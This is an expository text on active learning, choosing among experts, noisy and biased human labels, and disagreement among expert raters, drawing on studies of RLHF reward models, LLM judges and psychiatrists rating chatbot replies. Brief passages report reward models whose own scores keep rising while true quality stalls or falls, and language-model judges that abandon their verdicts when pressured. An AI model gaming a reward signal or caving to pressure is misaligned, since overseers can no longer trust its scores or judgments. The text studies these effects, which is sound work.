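Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, designed a learner that estimates the value of a question without a test set. It had to recognize main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks using 90 features from camera images and simulated sensor readings. At each turn, it could request a label for an object in view, ask for an example of a category, or, once only, ask which features mattered.

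It judges its own progress by a utility score:

*U* = *w*₁ × separation + *w*₂ × balance

The separation for a category such as fruit is the probability the learner gives to the most fruit-like object in view minus the probability it gives to the least fruit-like one. The learner averages this difference over the four categories. Balance is the number of training examples in the smallest category divided by the number in the largest. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much separation and balance count.

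For each possible question, the learner retrains itself on each answer the teacher might give and calculates the new score. It then averages these scores, weighted by the probability it assigns to each answer. Suppose the present score is 0.70 and the learner could request a label for a round object. If it assigns "fruit" a probability of 0.7 and "snack" 0.3, and those answers would lead to scores of 0.80 and 0.60, the expected score is 0.74. The learner picks the question with the highest expected score, and asks it only if that score is higher than the present one.

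For the question about features, it uses the subsets chosen by automatic feature-selection programs as stand-ins for the answers a person might give, because 90 features have 2⁹⁰ possible subsets, too many to work through.

Bullard and colleagues compared this utility method with learners that asked only for labels or only for examples, one that picked question types at random, and three that followed fixed rules starting with questions about features. When the objects always looked much the same, the fixed-rule learners and the utility method stopped improving after about 20 questions. The learners with only one type of question needed about 40 and were still less accurate. On a harder task, in which pasta moved from box to pot to bowl, the random learner improved suddenly whenever it happened to ask about features. A question that cuts 90 features down to a relevant few is evidently worth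 asking early, because it makes every later label more informative.

Being able to stay silent helped when the scene changed only once every 20 turns. The other learners asked at every turn, so they used up their 60 questions in 60 turns and collected many nearly identical examples. The utility method spread its questions over 374 turns, mostly asking soon after a change, and was significantly more accurate after 50 questions.

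The method does not count the teacher's effort. It used 32 to 52 percent of its questions to request examples, compared with 13 to 20 percent for a fixed-rule learner that used all three question types. Bullard and colleagues note that such requests often take a person more time. A simple correction would be to divide each question's expected gain by the minutes it would take to answer. The utility score is also based largely on the learner's own confidence, so it can be high when the learner is confidently wrong. One of the researchers acted as the teacher in all the experiments, so it is unclear how well other people's answers would work.

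### Choosing whom to ask

A project with several experts has to choose a person as well as a question. Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced proactive learning for this purpose in 2008. Standard active learning assumes a single oracle that always answers, is always right and always charges the same. Proactive learning drops these assumptions and chooses the case and the expert together. In a simple form, it picks the pair with the highest

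(chance of an answer × value of that expert's answer) / cost

Suppose the clinic can also use a trainee at $18 an hour, the rate Sullivan and colleagues paid their crowd workers. If the trainee works as fast as the nurse, a label costs 15 cents instead of 50. The table compares their labels on messages where the software's predictions are evenly split, using invented accuracy figures and assuming that mistakes are random.

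| Message | Person | Correct labels | Bits per label | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Nurse | 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Routine | Trainee | 80% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| Unusual symptoms | Nurse | 90% | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Unusual symptoms | Trainee | 60% | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The trainee is better value on routine messages, even though the nurse's labels carry more than twice as much information. On unusual symptoms, the trainee is barely more accurate than a coin toss, and the nurse is worth her higher price. Always choosing the cheaper person, or always the more accurate one, would waste money on one kind of message.

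The same method works for an expert who is reluctant to answer. A specialist who is right 99 percent of the time but answers only half of the requests provides 0.46 bits per request on average. If she charges $200 an hour and spends thirty seconds on each request, whether or not she answers, the clinic gets about 0.3 bits per dollar. It should save her for messages that the nurse cannot judge.

The learner has to estimate these percentages, which it can do by spending a small part of the budget on trial questions spread across the pool. This assumes that an expert who answers or declines one message will probably do the same with similar ones. Estimating accuracy also requires some reliable verdicts, which usually means paying a better expert to label the same messages.

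Experts can also differ in which kind of answer they give most efficiently, as the two tutoring experts did. If their answers were equally good, that project would have saved time by giving the faster labeler more of the labeling and the other expert more of the questions.

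## What wrong or careless answers do to the learner

The comparison between the nurse and the trainee assumed that their mistakes are random. A random mistake is a slip that the same person might not make on the next message, such as clicking the wrong button at the end of a shift. A systematic mistake recurs in the same circumstances. For example, if the nurse skims the ends of long messages, she will keep missing the symptoms that patients mention last. Both are mistakes by her own standard, because she would change the label if she read the message carefully, but they affect the software very differently.

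### Why repetition cures only random mistakes

Suppose the nurse's labels are wrong 10 percent of the time, at random, on messages that are equally likely to be urgent or not. Each label then carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1:

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

If three people with the same error rate label a message independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

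3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If people choose between two equally likely labels and each independently errs 10 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. But repeated labels are not always the best use of the budget. Three labels on one message provide 0.86 bits of information in total, while one label on each of three unrelated messages provides 1.59. A model in training can average over similar messages, so repetition is most useful for a test set or for cases where one mistake would be serious.

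If all three people skim the ends of long messages, they will be wrong about the same ones, and the majority will be wrong as often as each person is, 10 percent of the time. If about half of each person's mistakes are shared, the majority will be wrong 5.7 percent of the time, and even using a hundred people could not bring that rate below 5 percent.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that follow a pattern. When 10 percent of the labels on a group of urgent messages are wrong at random, the model learns to give those messages a probability of about 0.9 of being urgent, so it still classifies them correctly. When the wrong labels are all on long messages, the model learns that long messages are less urgent, and more labels with the same error make it more confident. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about reward models in reinforcement learning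 from human feedback (RLHF). Raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias on certain kinds of question, and a reward model is likely to learn that bias as if it were a preference.

The clinic can measure the nurse's random mistakes by having her relabel 100 old messages without seeing her earlier labels. If she is wrong 10 percent of the time at random, the two sets of labels will differ on about 18 messages (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Her systematic mistakes will not show up, because she will repeat them.

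Inconsistent raters can also skew ratings in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes experiments on two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted the average rating by 13.2 points and, for 18.6 percent of prompts, reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Random errors would mostly have canceled out, leaving the average about the same.

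### How far one mistake spreads

The damage also depends on the form of the answer, as these invented examples show.

| Form | Wrong answer | What the software may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Not urgent" for one patient with new chest pain | One wrong verdict, which labels on similar messages can outweigh |
| Rationale | Underlining only "this morning" | Any message that mentions the morning is more urgent |
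| Critique | "Too alarming", about a draft that rightly told a patient to come in today | Softer advice for other patients who need to come in |
| Rule | "Requests for early repeat prescriptions are not urgent" | A wrong label for every exception |

A wrong rule tends to make the same mistake repeatedly, as the chest-pain rule did when it mislabeled strained muscles. Suppose the rule about prescriptions matches 2,000 messages and labels 90 percent of them correctly, but all 200 wrong labels are on messages from patients who have lost insulin or another drug they cannot go without. If the nurse labeled the messages by hand and made random mistakes at the same rate, she would mislabel only about 20 of those 200, so a model could learn the correct verdict for these patients from her labels but not from the rule's.

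To outweigh the rule's wrong labels, she would have to label roughly as many of these messages correctly. But once someone notices the problem, a rule is much easier to fix than scattered labels. She can add one exception and have a program relabel all 2,000 messages, whereas someone would have to find the 200 scattered mistakes one by one.

A rationale highlighted in the wrong place does more harm than one that is too wide. If the nurse highlights the whole sentence about her patient's chest, the method of Zaidan and colleagues still lets the learner give all the weight to "chest". But if she highlights only "this morning", the learner must give those words weight or incur a penalty.

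Careless written reasons can spoil a whole dataset. Yao, Jindal and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Labels* that many researchers found the human explanations in CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, noisy and low in quality. Another team then designed a careful annotation protocol and collected better explanations.

### Learning from explanations that are sometimes wrong

Discriminative feature feedback is especially vulnerable to careless answers because the original method assumes that every feature the teacher names is reliable. Suppose the learner predicts that a dolphin is a fish and cites a halibut as its example of a fish. A good correction, in an example from Sabato, is that fish have gills. If the teacher carelessly says that the dolphin is grey, she has named a real difference from a brown halibut, but the learner will narrow its fish rule to animals that are not grey, which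 wrongly excludes every grey fish.

Dasgupta and Sabato proved that treating such answers as true and writing more complicated rules to fit them can fail badly. With *d* possible features, a task that needed only one group of animals can come to need more than *d* groups, and the number of features may be unlimited.

One method counts how often the teacher has named each feature against a rule and adds the corresponding condition only after more than *s* mentions, where *s* is the largest number of faulty cases that could point to the same feature. It also deletes rules with too many conditions or too many unrelated objections. The learner repeats some mistakes until there are enough mentions to add a condition.

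Sabato's later algorithm is simpler. It accepts each feature immediately but deletes any rule that reaches *m* conditions, where *m* is the number of groups. A sound rule has at most *m* − 1 conditions, one for each of the other groups, so a rule with *m* conditions must contain an error or have started from a faulty case.

For *k* faulty cases, the two methods make at most this many mistakes:

Dasgupta and Sabato: (*m* + *k*)((*s* + 1)(*m* − 1) + *k* + 2)

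Sabato: *m*(*m* − 1) + *mk*

With 10 groups and 5 faulty cases, no two of which point to the same feature, the limits are 375 and 140. If every group has its own label, another of Sabato's algorithms makes at most 2*m*(*m* − 1) + 6*k* mistakes on average for *m* groups and *k* faulty cases. Each faulty case therefore raises this limit by only six, however many groups there are.

The later work also improved the guarantee for cases that arrive at random. The earlier method's long-run mistake rate could be on the order of *m*² times the share of faulty cases. With 10 groups and 1 percent faulty cases, that limit is about 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Sabato's method can bring the rate down to the share of faulty cases, given enough cases.

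Waiting for confirmation works best when a teacher's errors are unrelated to each other. If she gives "grey" as the difference every time a dolphin appears, her second answer seems to confirm the first, and the learner has to set *s* high to avoid accepting the mistake.

### What noisy preferences do to language models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10 to 50 percent of 160,800 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and used them to train reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and about 33 percent for the larger. Accuracy changed much less. With 10 percent of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

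A smaller score gap is not necessarily harmful, because the better answer can still score higher. Suppose people prefer one answer 90 percent of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a gap of 2.2. If 20 percent of the labels are swapped at random, that answer is still labeled the winner 74 percent of the time, and the gap falls to 1.05. In actual training, however, some rankings did change. With 30 percent of labels swapped at random, the smaller model reversed about 20 percent of the verdicts it gave after training on the original labels.

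Mistakes on close pairs did the most damage. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed 40 percent of its verdicts, compared with 23 percent when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs. People probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so random swaps may understate the harm of human error. Uncertainty sampling adds to the problem because it selects these pairs for labeling.

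Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a question. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than a random choice, but the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. The reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks, so the results show how far the other models departed from it, not what people would have thought of the answers.

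The size of the error also matters. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark after training on clean ratings, and between 0.808 and 0.846 when the ratings had been shifted along the scale. Replacing half of the ratings with arbitrary ones lowered the score to 0.757.

These experiments used artificial errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied real errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that answer them. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong answers did not reliably help.

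Zhu and Kang also explain why earlier studies had found this kind of training so tolerant of errors. One set of mathematics answers, which researchers had believed were all wrong, contained at least 16 percent correct answers. After Zhu and Kang removed those, training on the wrong answers gave 9 percent lower accuracy on a standard test than training on correct ones. Yet the model's average reward during training was 149 percent higher, because the wrong answers had come from the same model and were easy for it to produce again. As in Wu's experiment, the problem was not visible in the learner's own scores.

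### Weighting answers by their consistency

One remedy is to correct suspicious labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's choices differed from the human preferences in 25 percent of HH-RLHF and 20 percent of another dataset. The researchers reversed all of these labels, and language models trained on the changed data improved more than those trained on the original data. Some of the reversals probably made correct labels wrong, but the corrections outweighed these errors.

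A gentler remedy is to give doubtful labels less influence. Ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) proposes weighting each comparison by how strongly reliable annotators agree about it.

Nobody knows the annotators' reliability in advance, so the method estimates it together with the correct verdicts. It starts with provisional verdicts and, for each type of verdict, calculates how often each annotator chose the first answer, the second or a tie. It uses these rates to improve the verdicts, and repeats both steps until the results settle. An annotator's reliability, *q*, is the average of their chances of recognizing a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie. The method drops comparisons whose most probable verdict is a tie.

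For each remaining comparison, let *P* be the share of the votes, weighted by reliability, that went to the first answer. Tie votes do not count here. The consistency *s* and the weight in training are

*s* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*)

weight = ½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1)

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with consistency. Suppose one annotator with a reliability of 0.8 prefers the first answer, and two with 0.6 prefer the second. The first answer gets 40 percent of the weighted vote, so *s* is 0.03 and, with λ = 1, the weight is 0.51. If all three had agreed, it would have been 0.88. The formula never gives a weight below one half, so disputed comparisons still have considerable influence.

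Huang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The table shows how often the Llama model's answers beat those of a GPT-4 model. The first test corrects for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights, without estimated reliability | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated reliability, without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
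| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability, which changed the verdicts and raised the share of ties from 12 to 29 percent. The weights added about one point. Results with other models and training methods were mixed, and one Qwen model scored 77.1 percent on Arena-Hard with the full method, down from 78.2.

The method estimates reliability from agreement between annotators, so it can detect careless annotators but not mistakes they share. If three trainees skim the ends of messages and the nurse reads them in full, the trainees will agree with one another and the method may rate her as the unreliable one. It also works poorly for people who label only a few cases. Most of the annotators with very low scores had contributed too few labels for a stable estimate.

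### Errors added after the expert has answered

Sometimes the expert's answer is right but the processing corrupts it. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated answers. Someone found the bug only months after release, while inspecting the data by hand, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

This problem is more persistent with rubrics, because a model judge may apply a sound criterion differently each time. Suppose the nurse's rubric rewards replies that "convey urgency without alarming the patient". If the judge's verdicts on the same draft are yes, no, yes, no and yes, training on any one of them rewards or punishes the draft by chance. *RAR²* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and three universities, found that such unstable criteria made up more than 40 percent of the training signal on HealthBench.

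Their method has the judge check every answer against every criterion five times. A useful criterion gets the same verdict each time for a given answer but different verdicts for different answers. The share of the variation in the average verdicts that reflects real differences between answers is

ρ = *K*φ / (1 + (*K* − 1)φ)

where *K* is the number of repeated judgments and φ is the correlation between two judgments of the same answer. If φ is 0.2, a single judgment gives a ρ of 0.2, but averaging five raises it to 0.56. If φ is 0.1, five judgments reach only 0.36. During training, the method drops a criterion unless ρ is probably at least one half. It keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to decide, and it lets developers protect some from removal. The clinic would need that protection for safety, since dropping an unsteady criterion about dangerous advice would leave such advice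 unpunished.

On HealthBench, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2 to 49.7 percent and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.7 to 74.3 percent, compared with averaging the same number of judgments and keeping every criterion. Seven judgments gave little or no improvement over five.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. When the judge always chose its most probable output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15 percent lower than when it reasoned at length. This replaced random error with systematic error, which cannot be detected by repeating the judgment.

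Judges also differ in their biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same rubrics with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 before training. Some judges encouraged very long answers. With one, 97 percent of the trained model's answers reached a cap of 4,000 characters, up from 4 percent before training.

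Averaging two judges' scores gave 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone (0.338). Ignoring the roughly 5 percent of answers on which they disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. With another pair of judges, the result reached 0.364 when the more confident judge was also given more weight. But if both judges favor long answers, they will not disagree about them, so this filter will not remove that bias.

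### How the question shapes the answer

The way a learner presents its queries can also cause mistakes. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), 36 crowd workers judged whether people in census records earned more than $80,000 a year. Each worker answered 20 queries from a model at the start of its training and 20 from one that had learned from about 200 labels. One group saw only the record, another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw both, plus a chart of the features behind the prediction.

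Seeing the model's reasoning, rather than its prediction alone, helped people who had done well in practice trials label more accurately. It also made those who had done badly more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Psychologists call it anchoring when a suggestion pulls a person's judgment toward it. With only 12 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and Ghai and colleagues found no significant harm to the trained model. Still, it would be safer for the clinic to collect a trainee's verdict before showing the software's reasoning.

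The workers who saw the reasoning could also comment on it. They wrote 258 comments, but about 45 percent were unusable, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. In 81 comments, the most common useful kind, workers asked the model to change how much a feature counted, as in "Too much weight put into being married". Asking a narrower question, such as which feature should count less, might get more usable answers than inviting any comment.

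Label accuracy also depended on which cases were chosen. Workers who saw only the record got 67 percent of labels right for the early model but 54 percent for the later one, because uncertainty sampling had left the hardest cases. If the mistakes were random and the cases evenly split, each label carried about 0.08 bits of information early on and 0.005 later. The later model hardly improved, but it was near its limit, and even perfect labels would have added little.

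Asking people for reasons does not guarantee that they notice a mistake. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 crowd workers chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a new page. On four of the 20 trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to point out the swap 91 percent of the time. One worker chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. A system that asks for reasons should therefore keep both answers in view, so that the expert explains the choice she made.

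Model judges that replace people have a different weakness, which is that they often reverse their choices when challenged. Wu told 13 language models that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The typical model switched to that answer 91 percent of the time.

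## When competent experts disagree

Two careful experts can read the same message, label it differently and stand by their answers, whereas an expert who has made a slip will usually correct it once she sees it. Suppose a patient has written to a clinic every week for two months about the same chest pain, and tests have found nothing wrong. The nurse marks his latest message urgent because she does not want to miss a heart attack. The doctor marks it not urgent because getting a same-day call each time is making the patient more anxious. Developers usually handle such conflicts by taking a majority vote or averaging the ratings.

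### Why averaging should work

The argument for averaging assumes that each case has one right answer, that the experts' errors are independent, and that these errors center on the right answer. An expert's rating is then

rating = *t* + *b* + *e*

where *t* is the right rating, *b* is the expert's habitual strictness or leniency, and *e* is a random slip. Slips partly cancel out, as they do in a vote, so quadrupling the number of experts halves their typical effect on the average. Strictness cancels only if the strict and lenient experts happen to balance around *t*. If they don't, a larger panel just gives a more precise wrong answer.

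### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this reasoning in mental health. They wrote 90 messages about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and four language models replied to each. After practicing together for 90 minutes with a shared rubric, three certified psychiatrists used it to rate the 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

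The share of identical ratings is a poor measure of agreement because some matches occur by chance. If two nurses each mark 90 percent of messages not urgent, they will agree on 82 percent even if they label at random. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the nurses agree on 91 percent, kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement and can weight large gaps between ratings more heavily than small ones. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

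The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from other disagreements between them. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Average rating by A, B and C |
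|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
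| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

Reliability for a single psychiatrist was in the poor range on every factor. For boundaries, only about 9 percent of the variation came from differences between replies. The negative alpha means that the three ratings of a reply were further apart than ratings drawn at random from the whole set.

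Jafari and colleagues write that disagreement was greatest over suicide and self-harm, which were the subject of all six of the most disputed replies. But ratings of replies about suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.598 points, slightly less than the 0.602 for hallucinations and only about a seventh of a point more than the 0.461 for ADHD.

### Where the argument for averaging fails

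The psychiatrists' differences looked systematic rather than like random variation around a shared answer. Psychiatrist A gave a higher rating than C in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. On boundaries, which concerns how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' grades differed. C gave a high grade only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A gave one if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which the rubric defines as a slightly too directive reply with a partial disclaimer, a description neither psychiatrist had chosen.

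The average also depends on who is on the panel. The three psychiatrists' average for boundaries was 3.16, but it would have been about 2.60 if someone with C's standard had replaced A. If their differences were independent, a panel of 32 psychiatrists would raise the ICC for boundaries to 0.75. The panel's average would then reliably measure the average opinion of such psychiatrists, but that opinion could still be wrong.

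Some replies also probably have no single right rating. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community could be wrong for another. B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and added that raters have to imagine the patient and may imagine different ones. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from missing information, and the psychiatrists might agree if they knew who had written the message.

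Jafari and colleagues infer that a reward model trained on the ratings would learn the raters' personal standards along with the quality of the replies, but they did not train one. The closest evidence from trained models is in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that standard reward models fail to account for differences between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* also traced most disagreements in existing preference data to causes such as underspecified tasks and answer style, not to random noise.

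The harm would also depend on the type of label. If one psychiatrist scores every reply one point lower than another does, both will still prefer the same reply in a comparison, and a reward model trained on comparisons will not learn the difference in strictness. But comparisons would not remove a difference in priorities. For example, B might prefer a warm reply without a disclaimer, while C might prefer a cooler reply that includes one.

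### How much three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning that experts disagreed this much in at least one careful study. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent their profession. Each rated every reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent their own ratings would have been. They also judged each reply as a response to a single message, without the patient's history, manner or later reactions.

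A low ICC can also mean that the replies were too similar to tell apart. The average harm ratings were all close to 4 or higher, so the psychiatrists had few real differences to detect.

The rubric may have caused part of the largest disagreement. On boundaries, it describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither. C seems to have based their score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the absence of overstepping.

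Part of the case for coherent clinical outlooks rests on a misreading. Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the replies, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. But in the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies as safer than the other two experts did. C's explanation for the boundaries ratings still holds, but the ratings as a whole do not show a consistently strict outlook.

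They doubt that more training would have helped, because long discussions might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. A project at the mental health company Spring Health, however, suggests that training and clearer instructions can make a large difference. In an early round described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), pairs of clinicians gave the same chatbot conversation different safety ratings 57 percent of the time. The project's developers blamed limited training and an unclear rubric, and improved both.

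In the next round, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Alpha was 0.77, and pairs of ratings differed only 17 percent of the time. The conversations, the raters and the rating scale had also changed, so training and clearer wording may not explain all of the improvement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health.

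In the most common type of remaining disagreement, which made up 27.5 percent of the total, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The new rubric had also settled the question that divided A and C by rating a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as suboptimal. The clinicians may have had different opinions about that, but the form did not collect them.

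### Telling an unclear instruction from a real difference of view

A project can find out how much disagreement comes from its instructions by having several people label the same cases independently, clarifying whatever confused them, and having them label new cases. Clarification should reduce disagreement caused by unclear wording, but not real differences of view. Checking the instructions for obvious gaps first can save experts' time. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis in which 77 percent of the human evaluation guidelines examined had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case.

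For each of seven tasks in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten professional annotators labeled about 50 cases and listed the points that confused them. The researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then independently labeled each of 1,500 cases. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Categories | Fleiss' kappa | Cases where at least four of five agreed |
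|---|---|---|---|
| Type of purchase on a bill | 31 | 0.84 | 86.1% |
| Whether a picture matches a text | 3 | 0.56 | 89.9% |
| Whether a text reveals private facts about illness | 2 | 0.39 | 80.1% |
| Type of social media text | 15 | 0.45 | 44.8% |

The annotators agreed slightly more often when matching pictures than on bills, but kappa is much lower for the pictures because chance agreement is more likely with only three categories.

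These figures measure only the disagreement left after the revision, so they don't show how much the revision removed. Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement reflects hard cases, because all five annotators gave different labels only about 1 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because an instruction with two plausible readings would split five people three to two, and five different labels are impossible in a task with two categories.

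In one of their examples, three annotators classified a bill from the Leisure Tea House as food and dining, and two as culture and leisure. The guidelines put drinks in the first category and leisure venues in the second. A sentence assigning tea houses to one of them would settle the matter, and probably nobody would object. So when annotators still disagree after one revision, the cause may be another gap in the guidelines.

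Revision can also hide disagreement. If the clinic rules that all chest pain is urgent, even after normal tests, the doctor can apply the rule and still think it harms the anxious patient. The doctor's and nurse's labels will then match, although the two disagree as much as before. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prescriptive labeling, which requires people to apply a rubric, from descriptive labeling, which asks for their own judgment. To find out whether its experts agree, a project should ask whether they accept the rule as well as whether they can follow it.

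A team that collects expert judgments should also ask the experts why they differ. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and classified the causes. They had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 percent of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid.

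### What each kind of answer does with a disagreement

Labels record that experts disagree but not why. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts related to anxiety and disagreed on 489. Two reviewers then settled each dispute, siding with one annotator 164 times and the other 245 times, and choosing a different label 80 times. They did not record their reasons, so the data do not show whether a disputed label was a slip, a misreading of the guidelines or a defensible opinion. The reviewers also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators had agreed. Most of those changes moved posts out of a catch-all category, so the annotators had often made the same mistake.

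Explanations show what a disagreement is about. The nurse chose the label "urgent" because the pain might still come from the patient's heart, and the doctor chose "not urgent" because urgent calls feed the patient's anxiety. Once the clinic has these reasons, which the labels alone would not reveal, it can look for an answer that meets both concerns, such as a weekly appointment with clear instructions about when to call an ambulance.

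A rule clarification settles a disagreement by choosing a side, which makes later labels consistent but doesn't show that the chosen side is right. Cisco's first harassment codebook, for example, consistently excluded abuse of politicians that human annotators considered harassment. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes Spring Health's safety test, says the test's rubric is expected to change as clinicians' consensus about best practice changes. A clinic should record who made each ruling and why, so that it can reopen the question later.

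### Settling the question or keeping both views

In adjudication, another expert reviews and decides each dispute. This works best when the answer is in the evidence. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used adjudication for questions about the medical records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The adjudicator read the same records and could accept either answer or give a new one. If only one annotator had answered, the adjudicator still checked that answer. The adjudicator also classified disagreements, separating minor errors from different clinical conclusions and from questions with more than one defensible reading. A project can use those categories to decide whether to correct a label or rewrite the question.

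Jafari and colleagues oppose adjudication for disputes like the one over disclaimers. They argue that it assumes discussion can reveal a correct answer, and that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Their objection is strongest when the project presents the result as the truth. A clinic still needs a policy for its queue, and it can adopt one without claiming every competent doctor would agree.

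Other projects give one person authority over the rules. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' characteristics from text, annotators discussed borderline cases and added clarifications to a shared document when an ambiguity kept recurring. A senior expert audited the labels and made the final decision on discrepancies. In the tutoring project, He and colleagues told the model that rewrote the codebook to take rules only from the expert's answers and to leave open any question the expert had not settled. This prevents the model from inventing a compromise, but it also builds any blind spot the expert has into the rules.

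Jafari and colleagues prefer to preserve disagreement. They recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, so that each rating comes with the outlook behind it. They would average ratings only on factors where the experts agree well enough.

A simpler method keeps the share of people who chose each label. If three of five people call a comment moderately abusive and two call it severe, the model learns to predict 60 percent moderate and 40 percent severe. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested this on arguments with unstated parts. Annotators disagreed most on the implicit cases. The model found 70.6 percent of these, up from 60.8 percent with majority labels. The training objective changed too, so the spread of labels may not explain the whole gain.

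A November 2026 result suggests that much of the benefit is available without retraining. Bisharat and colleagues studied 9,553 abusive Instagram comments, each labeled by five crowd workers. All five agreed on severity for only 4.1 percent of the comments. The researchers compared a model's prediction of the share of workers choosing each label with the actual share, using the Brier score, which is based on squared differences and is lower for better predictions.

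| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| The same, with less extreme probabilities | 0.182 |
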